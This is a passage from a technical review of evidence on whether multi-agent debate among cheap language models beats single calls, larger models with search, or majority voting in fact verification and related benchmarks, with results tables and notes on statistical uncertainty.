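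The test would be easy to add. Jeong and colleagues describe a judge that already receives the retrieved evidence from every round along with the agents' answers. Removing the answers and scores from its prompt, and using it on every claim, would create the missing condition. If that single call scored about 70%, the debate would have added almost nothing; a score of about 60% would mean the debate added roughly 11 points.

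The single call may do worse when documents contradict each other. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested this on question answering, with GPT-4o-mini among the models. It compared a single call that read all the documents with a method called MADAM-RAG, in which each agent answered from one document and an aggregator model combined the answers. The agents could then revise their answers after reading the aggregator's summary, for up to three rounds. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong ones.

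| Test | One call, all documents | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| FaithEval: some documents contain planted errors | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| AmbigDocs: the question has several right answers | 51.5 | 63.0 |
| RAMDocs: both problems, plus irrelevant documents | 25.0 | 28.0 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0 on FaithEval with no documents, and lower when it read them all in one call. This is the best evidence that splitting up documents can help a cheap model. However, these tests were built around conflicting documents, and documents about a typical FEVER claim may agree much more often.

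The exchange between agents accounted for about a third of the gain in the one case where the results allow a split. With Llama-3.3-70B, MADAM-RAG beat the single call on FaithEval by 15.8 points, and the later rounds, in which the agents responded to each other, contributed 5.3 of them. The other 10.5 came from having separate agents read the documents and an aggregator combine their answers before the exchange began.

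### An earlier answer from MADKE

*Learning to Break* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced MADKE, Tool-MAD's nearest rival, which is very close to the missing condition for fact verification. MADKE searches once, before the debate, and puts passages from Wikipedia and Google in a shared pool. Each of the two debaters picks up to three passages from the pool before each answer. A judge ends the debate when the two agree; otherwise it stops after three rounds. Another model then summarises the result.

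Wang, Du and colleagues compared this with a single call given the whole pool. The table shows the percentage of 500 FEVER claims that each method labelled correctly.

| Backbone | One call, no retrieval | Debate, no retrieval | One call, whole pool | MADKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.8 | 54.8 | 64.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 53.6 | 52.0 | 66.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 59.6 | 51.6 | 66.8 | 68.6 |

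Retrieval alone added between 7 and 13 points. Adding debate lowered the score for the two smaller backbones and raised it for the largest. With 500 claims, the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 3 points, or about 2 if the test is paired, so none of the three changes from adding debate is clearly different from zero.

GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the study, scored 60.8 without retrieval. A single call to Qwen1.5-72B with retrieval beat that score by 6.0 points, and MADKE with the same Qwen model beat it by 7.8. Wang, Du and colleagues credit MADKE's lead to the combination of debate and retrieved knowledge, but the single call achieved most of that lead without debate. Even GPT-3.5-Turbo beat GPT-4-Turbo once it could read the pool of retrieved knowledge.

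Debate looked more useful on other tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with open-ended answers, Qwen1.5-32B got 63.2% right without retrieval, 55.4% when one call read the whole pool, and 83.8% with MADKE. On multiple-choice medical questions, where the pool included textbooks instead of Google results, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 65.5%, 54.5% and 69.7% in the same conditions. The extra passages seem to have distracted the single call, while the debaters could ignore the unhelpful ones. But a single agent could also select passages before answering, and without a test of that setup, the gain can't be credited to debate.

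MADKE's results may also help explain why Tool-MAD benefited from two sources. Both MADKE debaters could read everything in a shared pool of evidence. With Qwen1.5-72B on FEVER, they agreed on the correct label for 63.8% of claims when the pool held only Wikipedia passages, 62.2% when it held only Google results and 68.6% when it held both. In Jeong and colleagues' comparison, MADKE averaged 68.0 with GPT-4o-mini, about 5 points more than the Tool-MAD variants in which both agents had the same tool. If their version of MADKE kept the original pool, most of the benefit of mixing sources didn't depend on giving each agent its own source.

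The result doesn't hold for every underlying model. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 56.5 with MADKE, slightly less than it scored alone.

### Debates in which everyone reads the same evidence

He and colleagues removed search from the comparison by giving the same evidence to their debate system, DebateCV, and to the single-model systems. In DebateCV, one debater must argue that the claim is true and the other that it is false. After each round, a judge summarises the arguments and decides whether to continue. The judge gives the verdict after at most three rounds.

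They repeated the test with three sets of evidence. People had collected one for the dataset, and two automated systems, HerO and InFact, had each retrieved another. The single model they compared with debate also comes from HerO, whose developers fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B on AVERITEC claims.

| System | Human-collected evidence | HerO's evidence | InFact's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
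| One GPT-4o-mini call | 80.8 | 62.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini debate, no extra training | 74.6 | 54.8 | 61.2 |
| One fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4 | 70.2 | 67.8 |
| Debate with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judge | 83.4 | 72.8 | 73.6 |

Without extra training, debate lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5 to 8 points, largely because untrained judges tended to choose a neutral label when given two opposed arguments, even when the evidence settled the claim. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the rate of mistaken "not enough evidence" verdicts was 25.0%. That judge was right about 69% of the time when the debate stopped after one round but only 31% of the time after three. Claims that take three rounds are probably harder, so the length of the debate may not fully explain the drop.

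To train the judge, He and colleagues ran debates on 3,068 AVERITEC claims and showed it the transcripts with the correct verdicts. For the 936 cases the untrained judge had got wrong, GPT-4o wrote a new justification leading to the right label. After training, the rate of mistaken "not enough evidence" verdicts fell to 0.4%, and debate beat the fine-tuned single model by 2.6 to 5.8 points. The researchers repeated the trials at least five times and found all three leads statistically significant.

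This is good evidence that debate can help when the evidence is fixed. It doesn't quite isolate the effect of the exchange, because the two Llama models were trained differently and the debate used GPT-4o-mini debaters. The choice of debaters doesn't seem to matter much, though, since replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy only from 72.8% to 72.6% with HerO's evidence. The design still lacks a judge trained on two opposing arguments that the debaters wrote without seeing each other's. That comparison would show whether the rebuttals matter or whether arguing both sides is enough.

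Better evidence was worth considerably more than debate. A single GPT-4o-mini call gained 18 points when it received the human-collected evidence instead of HerO's.

*Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. Its system, CARP, breaks a claim into simpler statements and maps how they relate. It then plans how to check them and searches Wikipedia repeatedly, using what it has found to guide each new search. One team of agents looks for reasons to support each statement and another for reasons to reject it. The teams read each other's arguments and may revise their positions before a judge decides.

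Lo and colleagues measured how much the score fell when they removed the opposing teams and let the models decide directly from the same plan and retrieved documents. The test claims came from FEVEROUS and HOVER, a dataset in which each claim needs evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia articles. The score was macro-F1, which gives the two possible labels equal weight however common they are.

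| | HOVER, two articles | HOVER, three | HOVER, four | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARP without documents | 52.8 | 50.7 | 50.2 | 55.7 |
| CARP with documents | 74.6 | 65.5 | 62.8 | 71.3 |
| Loss without the opposing teams | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The documents added 13 to 22 points and the opposing teams added 1.5 to 3.2. Removing the map of related statements lowered scores by 2.7 to 5.2 points, a larger drop on every test than from removing the teams. Replacing the step-by-step search with a simpler one lowered scores by 2.1 points on two-article claims, 4.5 on four-article claims and 4.4 on FEVEROUS.

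Lo and colleagues ran each version once and published no error bars. The loss on FEVEROUS is probably larger than chance would produce, since it was measured on nearly 3,000 claims. The individual losses on HOVER are less certain, but they are all in the same direction. The benefit of debate was smallest for claims that needed three articles, although Lo and colleagues write that it grows with the complexity of the claim. The version without teams also made fewer model calls, so some of the small gain from debate may come from extra computation.

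CARP's own tests with parts removed are more useful for separating the effects of debate and search, since they keep the backbone model and retrieval method fixed. Its comparisons with other published systems can't show how much of the gain comes from debate, because those systems used different backbones and retrieval methods.

### A case in which debate added more than search

Han, Ma and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Beyond Detection*. They tested GPT-4o on 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had reviewed between January and June 2025, after the model's training data ended. They ran each method with and without evidence from Wikipedia.

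| Method | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| Simple debate | 68.5 | 70.7 |
| Structured debate | 74.1 | 77.9 |

The simple debate had two agents, four turns and a judge. The structured debate had two teams of four agents with assigned areas of expertise, five stages and a panel of judges. Without evidence, the structured debate beat a single call by 14.1 points. With evidence, it still led by 8.5 points, nearly three standard errors. Evidence added only 3.8 points to the structured debate.

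The simple debate fits the earlier results better. When both had evidence, it scored only 1.3 points higher than the single call. A single agent that criticised and revised its own answer scored 69.3 with evidence, so having an opponent made little difference there either. The structured debate therefore benefited from something more than two agents reading each other's answers, possibly its much larger number of calls.

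Two features of the test probably favoured debate over search. First, Wikipedia is a limited source for checking rumours from the past few months, so better retrieval might have added more. Second, the only possible verdicts were true and false, and Han and colleagues had the judges divide seven points between the sides on each criterion, which rules out a tie. The judges therefore could not avoid a decision by choosing a neutral label, which greatly lowered the score of an untrained judge in DebateCV.

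## Would the larger model still lose if it had the same tools?

The larger model probably wouldn't lose if it had the same tools, but Jeong and colleagues didn't test this directly. They compared GPT-4o-mini using debate and search with GPT-4o answering from memory. Their closest evidence comes from Llama-3.3-70B, which did about as well as GPT-4o when each worked alone, and slightly better than GPT-4o-mini when both used Tool-MAD.

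### Two models, with and without Tool-MAD

These are averages over the four datasets.

| Model | Alone | In Tool-MAD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.0 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | not tested | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.4 | 74.0 | 15.6 |

Tool-MAD raised both models' scores and cut Llama's lead over GPT-4o-mini from 11.4 points to 3.0. The lead shrank on every dataset. The remaining lead has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the two models may be equally good when both use Tool-MAD. The 8.4-point drop is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

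If GPT-4o gained as much as Llama did, it would score about 74.5, 3.5 points above GPT-4o-mini. That is only a guess, because a model that does better alone can do worse in a debate system. In MADKE, Llama averaged 11.5 points lower than GPT-4o-mini. Llama's AVERITEC score fell from 51.0 alone to 31.0 in MADKE, so that system seems to have suited it badly.

Access to documents could narrow the gap even without debate. A closed-book model has to rely on memory, and a larger model usually remembers more. That advantage matters less once both models can read the relevant document. Wang, Du and colleagues' FEVER results fit this explanation. Qwen1.5-72B led Qwen1.5-32B by 6.0 points without retrieval, but by only 0.4 when each model read the pool of documents in a single call.

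In the same tests, Qwen1.5-72B with search alone also outscored weaker models that had both search and debate. It beat MADKE with Qwen1.5-32B by 2.2 points and MADKE with GPT-3.5-Turbo by 5.6 points. Neither lead is clearly larger than chance could produce, but the results give no sign that debate put the weaker models ahead.

Jeong and colleagues ran a similar comparison by giving Llama a Wikipedia search tool in the ReAct set-up. Llama averaged 56.4, below GPT-4o-mini's 71.0 in Tool-MAD. But ReAct worked poorly overall with both models, so this result probably understates what a large model can do with search. On FEVER, where ReAct did help, Llama with ReAct scored 73.5 and GPT-4o-mini in Tool-MAD scored 73.0.

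Llama's smaller gain from Tool-MAD also fits a broader finding that a team of agents can stop being worthwhile once the underlying model is good enough alone. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied how the agents were organised and how capable the model was, while keeping the prompts, tools and compute budget constant.

### When search finds the verdict

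Search may have given GPT-4o-mini the answers as well as evidence. AVERITEC's claims come from fact-checking organisations that publish their verdicts online, so an agent searching the live web for a claim may find the fact-check and copy its verdict. Jeong and colleagues mention no limit on the dates or websites their web agent could use, and in the Fort Myers case it read news more recent than the dataset's label. If any of the four datasets is online with its labels, the agent could have copied those too.

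The results suggest that this kind of leakage was not the main source of the gain. On AVERITEC, web search did slightly worse than Wikipedia search, whether one agent or both could search the web. If the web agent had often found published verdicts, web search should have helped more than Wikipedia search.

Leakage could also help GPT-4o when it answers without search, since it may have seen some of the fact-checks in training. A cleaner test would block fact-checking sites and exclude pages published after the claim. Running Tool-MAD with and without those limits would show how much of its AVERITEC score depends on finding the published verdict.

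### What "not enough evidence" refers to

GPT-4o was at another disadvantage on FEVER, where "not enough evidence" means that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes the claim. A model without access to Wikipedia can't check this.

In an invented example, the claim is "The architect Ruta Melnik trained in Vilnius." Her Wikipedia article doesn't mention her training, but a newspaper profile says she studied there. The correct label is "not enough evidence". A closed-book model that learned the fact from the profile will wrongly answer "supported", while a model with no information about her may answer correctly. An agent that searches Wikipedia can find that the information is missing. Tool-MAD has only part of this advantage, because its web agent might find the profile and argue for "supported".

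About a third of FEVER's test claims have this label, so the effect could be substantial. FAVIQ has the opposite problem. It never uses the label, so a closed-book model loses a point whenever it answers that it can't recall the facts. A model with search will probably give that answer less often.

The same habit might explain GPT-4o's low score on AVERITEC, but this is hard to confirm because Jeong and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of its labels. Testing only supported and refuted claims, with only those two labels in the prompt, would reduce the problem. Letting GPT-4o search the same sources would also help, because it could then see what evidence was available.

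### A small team against a large agent with tools

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) did give the larger model tools. They used Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their team of agents has an orchestrator, a model that plans the work and hands it out.

1. The orchestrator reads the question, analyses it and divides the work into smaller tasks.
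2. It sends a task to one of three sub-agents. One searches the web, one writes and runs Python code, and one reads attached files.
3. The sub-agent replies in a single call, and a short record of the result goes into a shared memory.
4. The orchestrator reads the memory, then either assigns another task or gives the final answer.

The sub-agents do different jobs, never read each other's work and don't vote, so this isn't debate. The experiment therefore tests whether a small model with tools can match a larger one with tools, but not what debate would add.

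The single agents in the comparison use the same tools directly. In the runs below, the single agents and the team's orchestrator could write out a long chain of reasoning before acting, which is called "thinking". Scores are percentages of correct answers. GAIA contains practical questions that often need several tools, and MuSiQue's questions combine facts from several documents. GPQA covers graduate-level science, AIME is a mathematics competition, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains very hard academic questions.

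| System | GAIA | MuSiQue | GPQA | AIME | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 8B agent with tools | 21.8 | 13.0 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 3.0 |
| 8B team | 23.0 | 14.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 4.0 |
| One 32B agent with tools | 23.0 | 15.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 6.5 |

The 8B team tied with the 32B agent on GAIA, beat it on AIME and scored lower on the other three benchmarks. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* claims in its conference abstract that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single agents with tools on GAIA-style tasks, but these scores don't support that.

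The tie on GAIA is imprecise too. With 165 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so the true gap could be several points in either direction. The AIME lead, 33 correct answers out of 60 against 27, is only slightly more than one standard error.

GAIA and MuSiQue are the closest of these tests to fact-checking, because they depend heavily on finding information. On both, a single 8B agent with tools scored within two questions of the 8B team. It scored two questions below the 32B agent on GAIA and four below it on MuSiQue. The small model therefore achieved most of its success on these tests without a team.

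The team's larger gains over the single 8B agent, on GPQA and AIME, had little to do with collaboration. With thinking switched on, the orchestrator made no tool calls on AIME and only five across GPQA's 198 questions, so the sub-agents did almost nothing. When Żywot and colleagues removed the shared memory, the team's score fell to 36.7 on AIME and 50.5 on GPQA, almost the same as a single 8B model that could think but had no tools (36.7 and 50.0). The gain probably came from making the model write an analysis first and then answer with that analysis in its context.

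The results depended heavily on thinking. Without it, the 32B agent with tools beat the 8B team 20.6 to 12.7 on GAIA, 47.0 to 42.4 on GPQA and 28.3 to 20.0 on AIME. The team was ahead only on MuSiQue and HLE, by 3 and 2.5 points. The comparison without thinking may be closer to that between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, since neither model is designed to write a long chain of reasoning before every answer.

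Żywot and colleagues also tested the larger model as the orchestrator of a team, which Jeong and colleagues did not do with GPT-4o. With thinking switched on for every agent, a 32B orchestrator scored between 21.2 and 23.6 on GAIA, depending on the size of its sub-agents, while the all-8B team scored 24.8. Here the larger model did not clearly benefit from the team, and the two sizes remained about level.

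The 8B team took 8.5 seconds per question on average, while the 32B agent took 34.3 seconds on the same hardware. Model size accounted for the smaller part of the difference, since the single 8B agent took 24.8 seconds. A single agent rereads its entire history at every step, while the team's orchestrator reads a short summary. A 32B agent that read a similar summary would probably be faster too.

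*Rethinking Scale* (2026) also supports giving a small model tools rather than putting it in a team. It compares open models of under 10 billion parameters working alone, as single agents with tools, and in teams that route work between agents. The single agents had the best balance of performance and cost, while the teams added overhead and brought limited gains.

### Debate with the larger model as judge

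*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested an actual debate in which both sides had the same information. Each of about 2,600 short stories describes someone's behaviour in one of 75 countries. The models classify the behaviour as following local etiquette, breaking it or doing neither. The prompt includes the relevant social norm, so no model has to recall it.

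The researchers paired seven models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in every combination. Both models in a pair answer, comment on each other's answer and then give a final answer. If they still disagree, Gemma-2-27B acts as judge. In a second version, each model can choose to criticise its own answer instead of its partner's.

Gemma-2-27B scored 79.2% alone and 80.1% after reviewing its own answer. The best small model scored 70.7% alone, and the best debating pair scored 80.4%. That pair was one of 21, each tested in two versions. Only four of the 42 results reached the 27B model's 79.2%, and their overall average was about 76%.

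The larger model also contributed to the debate scores because it was the judge. In the basic version, both debaters ended up with the right answer on 63.7% of stories, and the system scored 76.3% overall. The other 12.6 points came from stories on which the debaters disagreed and the 27B judge picked the right answer. A user of this system would still have to run the larger model whenever the small ones disagreed.

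The answers that the small models gave before the judge's decision are better evidence for debate. The small Gemma-2 model scored 68.9% alone, 72.5% after reviewing its own answer and 79.6% after working with EXAONE-3 in the second version. It matched the 27B model without that model's help, and it gained much less from self-review alone. But EXAONE-3 finished at only 65.5%, so a user would have to know which of the two to trust. Across all pairs in the basic version, the debaters averaged about 72% before judging, up from 67% alone.

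The larger model still had an advantage when every model was given the norm, which raised Gemma-2-27B's score by 23.4 points and the small models' scores by 14.2 to 20.8. In the FEVER results above, though, shared documents nearly closed the gap between two Qwen models. This may be because many FEVER claims are easy once the model has the right sentence, whereas in Ki and colleagues' task the model is given the right sentence and has to apply it. If so, a larger model with search would keep more of its advantage on claims that need careful interpretation.

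### Qwen against Claude Fable 5 at coding

A more recent comparison leaves the same gap in the evidence as the one between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. *GVS5H* ("Gorilla vs. 5 Humans"; Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) used several calls to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to slightly outscore one call to Claude Fable 5 on 100 hard programming problems. The system isn't a debate, and the number of calls isn't fixed.

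One call acts as manager and plans the work. Other calls act as workers, each with a fresh context, and carry out one task at a time. The workers share notes and the current program through files but never exchange messages directly. On 73 of the problems, the system runs each new program on the problem's sample tests and reports any failures to the manager. The cycle can repeat up to ten times.

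| Model | One call | With a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8 | 92.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88 | 95 |

The scores for the first three models are averages of five runs. Each Opus score comes from a single run with an earlier version of the system, which did not run the sample tests.

Qwen's 2-point lead over Fable 5 is too small to distinguish from chance, so they effectively tied. Fable 5 had one call per problem and no chance to correct a program that failed a sample test. Gao and colleagues left it out of the manager condition because of its cost. Opus 5 gained 7 points with a manager, so Fable 5 might well have improved too. But some models didn't improve. For example, Kimi-K3, a very large open model, scored 86 both with and without a manager when reasoning was switched on.

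Part of Qwen's 25.6-point gain came from producing code where a single call had produced none. That happened in 35 of its 500 single-call attempts, often because the model was still reasoning when it reached the output limit. The manager version solved 28 of those 35, which accounts for 5.6 points of the gain. Roughly doubling the limit raised the single-call score by only 3.2 points.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers graded the programs. The benchmark's standard grader put Fable 5 ahead of Qwen, 87.4 to 84.4. Gao and colleagues found that this grader mishandled one common way of reading input and rejected some valid answers to four problems. Their corrections, which seem reasonable, put Qwen ahead by adding 8 points to its score and 3 to Fable 5's.

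Sample tests make it easier for a team of small models to succeed at coding than at fact-checking. A failed test is strong evidence that a program is wrong, but a fact-checker has no equally reliable way to detect a wrong label.

Other coding studies have made a more equal comparison by giving small and large models the same budget. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that teams of ten Qwen3.8-27B agents beat five GPT-5.6-sol agents at the same price on four of eight tasks. The comparison uses the best result from several attempts, and extra attempts raised Qwen's best score more because its results varied more. A fact-checker couldn't easily use this advantage, because it would need a way to identify the best of its conflicting answers.

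Teams don't help every small model. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), every team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents scored no higher than a single agent and cost roughly twice as much.

### Newer models and small fact-checkers

GPT-4o is also dated. OpenAI released it in 2024, a few months before GPT-4o-mini, so comparing the two was reasonable at the time, but small models have improved a lot since then. Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this 27-billion-parameter model was only one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The index combines several tests. A small model released in 2026 might match GPT-4o's closed-book scores without debate or search. A new test should use a current larger model and let it search.

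The size of Tool-MAD's lead seems to depend a lot on which model it is compared with. In Jeong and colleagues' results, its average lead over DeepSeek-R1, which came out in 2025, was less than half its lead over GPT-4o. Neither of those models had search tools.

A small model can also catch up through training. In He and colleagues' AVERITEC tests, a single fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, without debate, did about as well as one GPT-4o-mini call with human-collected evidence, and better with evidence that automated systems retrieved. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o-mini's size, so this compares a small trained model with a cheap general one, and GPT-4o might have scored higher.

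The AVERITEC shared tasks are public competitions in which teams build systems to check the same set of claims. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, write that almost every competitive system in 2024 used a commercial model such as GPT-4o or an open model with many tens of billions of parameters. The 2025 competition required open models that could run on a single graphics processor with 23 gigabytes of memory and check each claim within a minute. Systems retrieved their evidence from a collection prepared in advance, which makes the comparison fairer than live search would.

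Ullrich and Drchal won with a simple two-step system that retrieves documents, then has a language model read them and produce the verdict. The ranking used a score that also depends on the quality of the evidence, so their score isn't comparable with Tool-MAD's 62% for labels alone. Still, the winning system met the competition's hardware and time limits without debate.

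## Does debate beat sampling the same cheap model several times and taking a vote?

On the evidence so far, debate usually does not beat sampling the same model several times and taking a vote. In the largest test on small models, debate beat a single agent but did no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers, and it used more than three times as many tokens. One study of a larger model put debate slightly ahead of voting, but the difference could be due to chance. These tests mostly used questions that the models answered without search, so they are only indirect evidence about fact-checking.

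### How many samples cost as much as a debate

A nine-sample vote matches the number of answers that three agents write in three rounds, but it uses fewer tokens than their debate, because no sample has to read another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of samples that would use as many tokens as the debate:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

- *K* is the number of agents.
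- *T* is the number of rounds.
- *r* is the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes. The rest of the sample is the prompt.

As in the basic protocol, the agents write *KT* answers and read (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1) answers. Reading an answer adds its tokens but no new prompt, so each reading counts as a fraction *r* of a sample.

If the prompt and the answer are equally long, *r* is 0.5. For three agents and three rounds, *k* = 9 + 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 15, so a vote with the same token budget would have 15 samples.

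The value of *k* depends on the task. For a short arithmetic question with a long solution, *r* is close to 1 and *k* approaches 21. If a fact-checker reads 2,700 tokens of documents and writes 300, *r* is 0.1 and *k* is only about 10, because both sides use most of their tokens to read the documents.

The formula assumes that all answers have the same length and that agents see only the previous round. If every prompt repeats all answers from earlier rounds, the number of samples becomes *KT* + ½*K*²*T*(*T* − 1)*r*, or 22.5 in the same example. Measured token counts are more reliable than either formula.

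The comparison doesn't always require debate and voting to use the same number of tokens. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, a vote that does as well as debate with fewer tokens shows that debate had no advantage. But debate can be credited with a gain only if it beats a vote that used at least as many tokens.

### Debate against nine-sample votes on 23 models

Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open models, all but one with 35 billion parameters or fewer. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four sets: arithmetic, school-level word problems (GSM8K), academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA). The debates followed Du and colleagues' protocol, with three agents and three rounds. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

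| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate beat a single agent by 3 to 7 points on every task except arithmetic, where most models already scored close to 100%. Voting gained about as much. It beat debate by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA, which is larger than chance would easily produce, but the other three differences between debate and voting are indistinguishable from zero.

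Results varied by model. On MMLU, debate scored higher than voting with 12 models and lower with 7. On CommonsenseQA, debate scored higher with 3 and lower with 16. With only 100 questions per task, a gap of a few points for one model could easily be chance, so these results don't show which models benefit from debate.

Voting matched or beat debate, even though debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens. If voting had processed as many tokens in total as debate, it would have had about 31 samples instead of nine.

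A fifth task asked for biographies of 40 computer scientists, and other models checked the claims in them. With debate, 55.6% of the claims were correct, compared with 54.6% for one agent and 64.6% for independent sampling. This comparison is weaker than the others because a program can't take a majority vote over biographies. Instead, the researchers pooled the claims from nine independent biographies and compared them with the claims from the three biographies that the debaters wrote. They attribute part of independent sampling's lead to this pooling.

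### Teams of different models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so different models might be able to correct more of each other's mistakes in a debate. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine samples, three from each member.

Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%. The 95% interval for voting's lead runs from 0.5 to 1.6 points, and the lead was almost the same on a second set of questions. Debate was ahead by 0.4 points when all three models in a team were strong, and it did worst in teams of middling and weak models. Teams of four different models did equally well with either method.

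When the researchers split the results by team type and task, debate had a statistically significant lead in one of 20 comparisons. In that comparison, four-model teams with an extra copy of their weakest member scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU when they debated. One such result in 20 comparisons may be due to chance.

Mixing models did help some weaker teams. In 19 cases, a debating team beat its best member by at least 10 points on a knowledge task. But in those cases, voting over samples from the same models gained more, an average of 16.4 points against 13.5 for debate. The benefit came from combining different models and didn't require them to debate.

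The researchers also tried to create variety by giving each copy of a model its own persona, such as a chess grandmaster or a Roman jurist. This lowered debate's average from 84.4% to 81.9%.

### What the first exchange adds

In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%.

Most of the benefit came by the second round. Ten mixed teams averaged 84.6% when they voted after one round, 87.2% after two, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after three, four and five. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell after the second round.

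The 2.6-point gain from the first exchange doesn't isolate the benefit of reading other answers, because a team has written three answers after one round and six after two. The nine-sample votes matched debate without any exchange, which suggests that three more independent samples would have produced some or all of the gain.

### Length limits that favoured one side

The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, caused the apparent disadvantage for debate that Ferreira and colleagues first found. A debater's prompt grows every round, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. When the prompt nearly filled the window, the model had no room to respond and returned an empty answer, which the scoring program counted as wrong.

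This happened with five models. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated, at least 93% of final-round answers were empty on three of the tasks. Across all comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points. After the researchers reran the affected debates with a 131,000-token context window, the gap fell to 0.06 points.

On the science questions in GPQA, by contrast, a software error made debate look better than voting. The error limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and under that limit debate led by 3.2 points. The limit hurt voting more because independent samples often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, while debaters could finish sooner by building on what others had written. With the limit corrected, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

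Similar faults may remain in the researchers' results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Voting beat debate there by 62.8% to 60.8%, but some individual models scored far below their one-agent results. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 72% to 61% with a nine-sample vote, and Qwen3.5-27B fell from 78% to 53% in debate. Drops that large look more like the effect of a length limit than of voting or debate.

### Nine published studies with a stronger baseline

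Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asked how often other studies' results would survive a comparison with voting. *PACE* distinguishes four kinds of baseline:

- a single pass;
- several independent samples combined by a vote, with no check that the costs are equal;
- a baseline that may use the same amount of a named resource, such as reasoning tokens or model calls;
- a curve showing how accuracy rises with cost, from which a reader can take the accuracy at the debate's own cost.

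The audit covered nine studies with 516 versions of multi-agent systems, including debates. Five of the studies reported both a single pass and a sampled baseline, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline.

Many of those 53 leads may have been due to chance. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that only 15 were clearly larger than chance even against the single pass. The other 70 wins survived, but some might disappear in an equal-token test, because the sampled baselines in these studies didn't necessarily have as many tokens as the multi-agent systems.

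Across all comparisons with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and failed to beat the baseline in 74% of cases.

These figures describe nine studies that are not a random sample, so they can't show how common such results are in the field. Six are sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, one study supplies 180 of the 516 versions, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a search protocol. A collection of papers introducing new debate systems would probably give a more favourable average, though it would have its own bias.

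### An equal-token test

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated for three rounds and answered 56.7% correctly, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples from the same model answered 58.1% correctly, using 13,982 tokens per question.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so a large advantage for debate is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The debate's measured cost was about that of 22 samples. With a larger pool of 24 samples, debate scored 2.6 points lower than voting.

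Taking a vote over the five first-round answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the full debate and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a difference well within the range of chance.

The content of the messages also seems to have mattered little. In one version of the debate, agents received messages about different questions, cut or repeated to the same length. They scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than the agents that read relevant messages.

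Debate made the agents agree more often, including when they were wrong. All five gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Agreement after debate is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among independent samples. This is a concern for Tool-MAD, whose stopping rule relies partly on agreement.

### Why an exchange can leave accuracy unchanged

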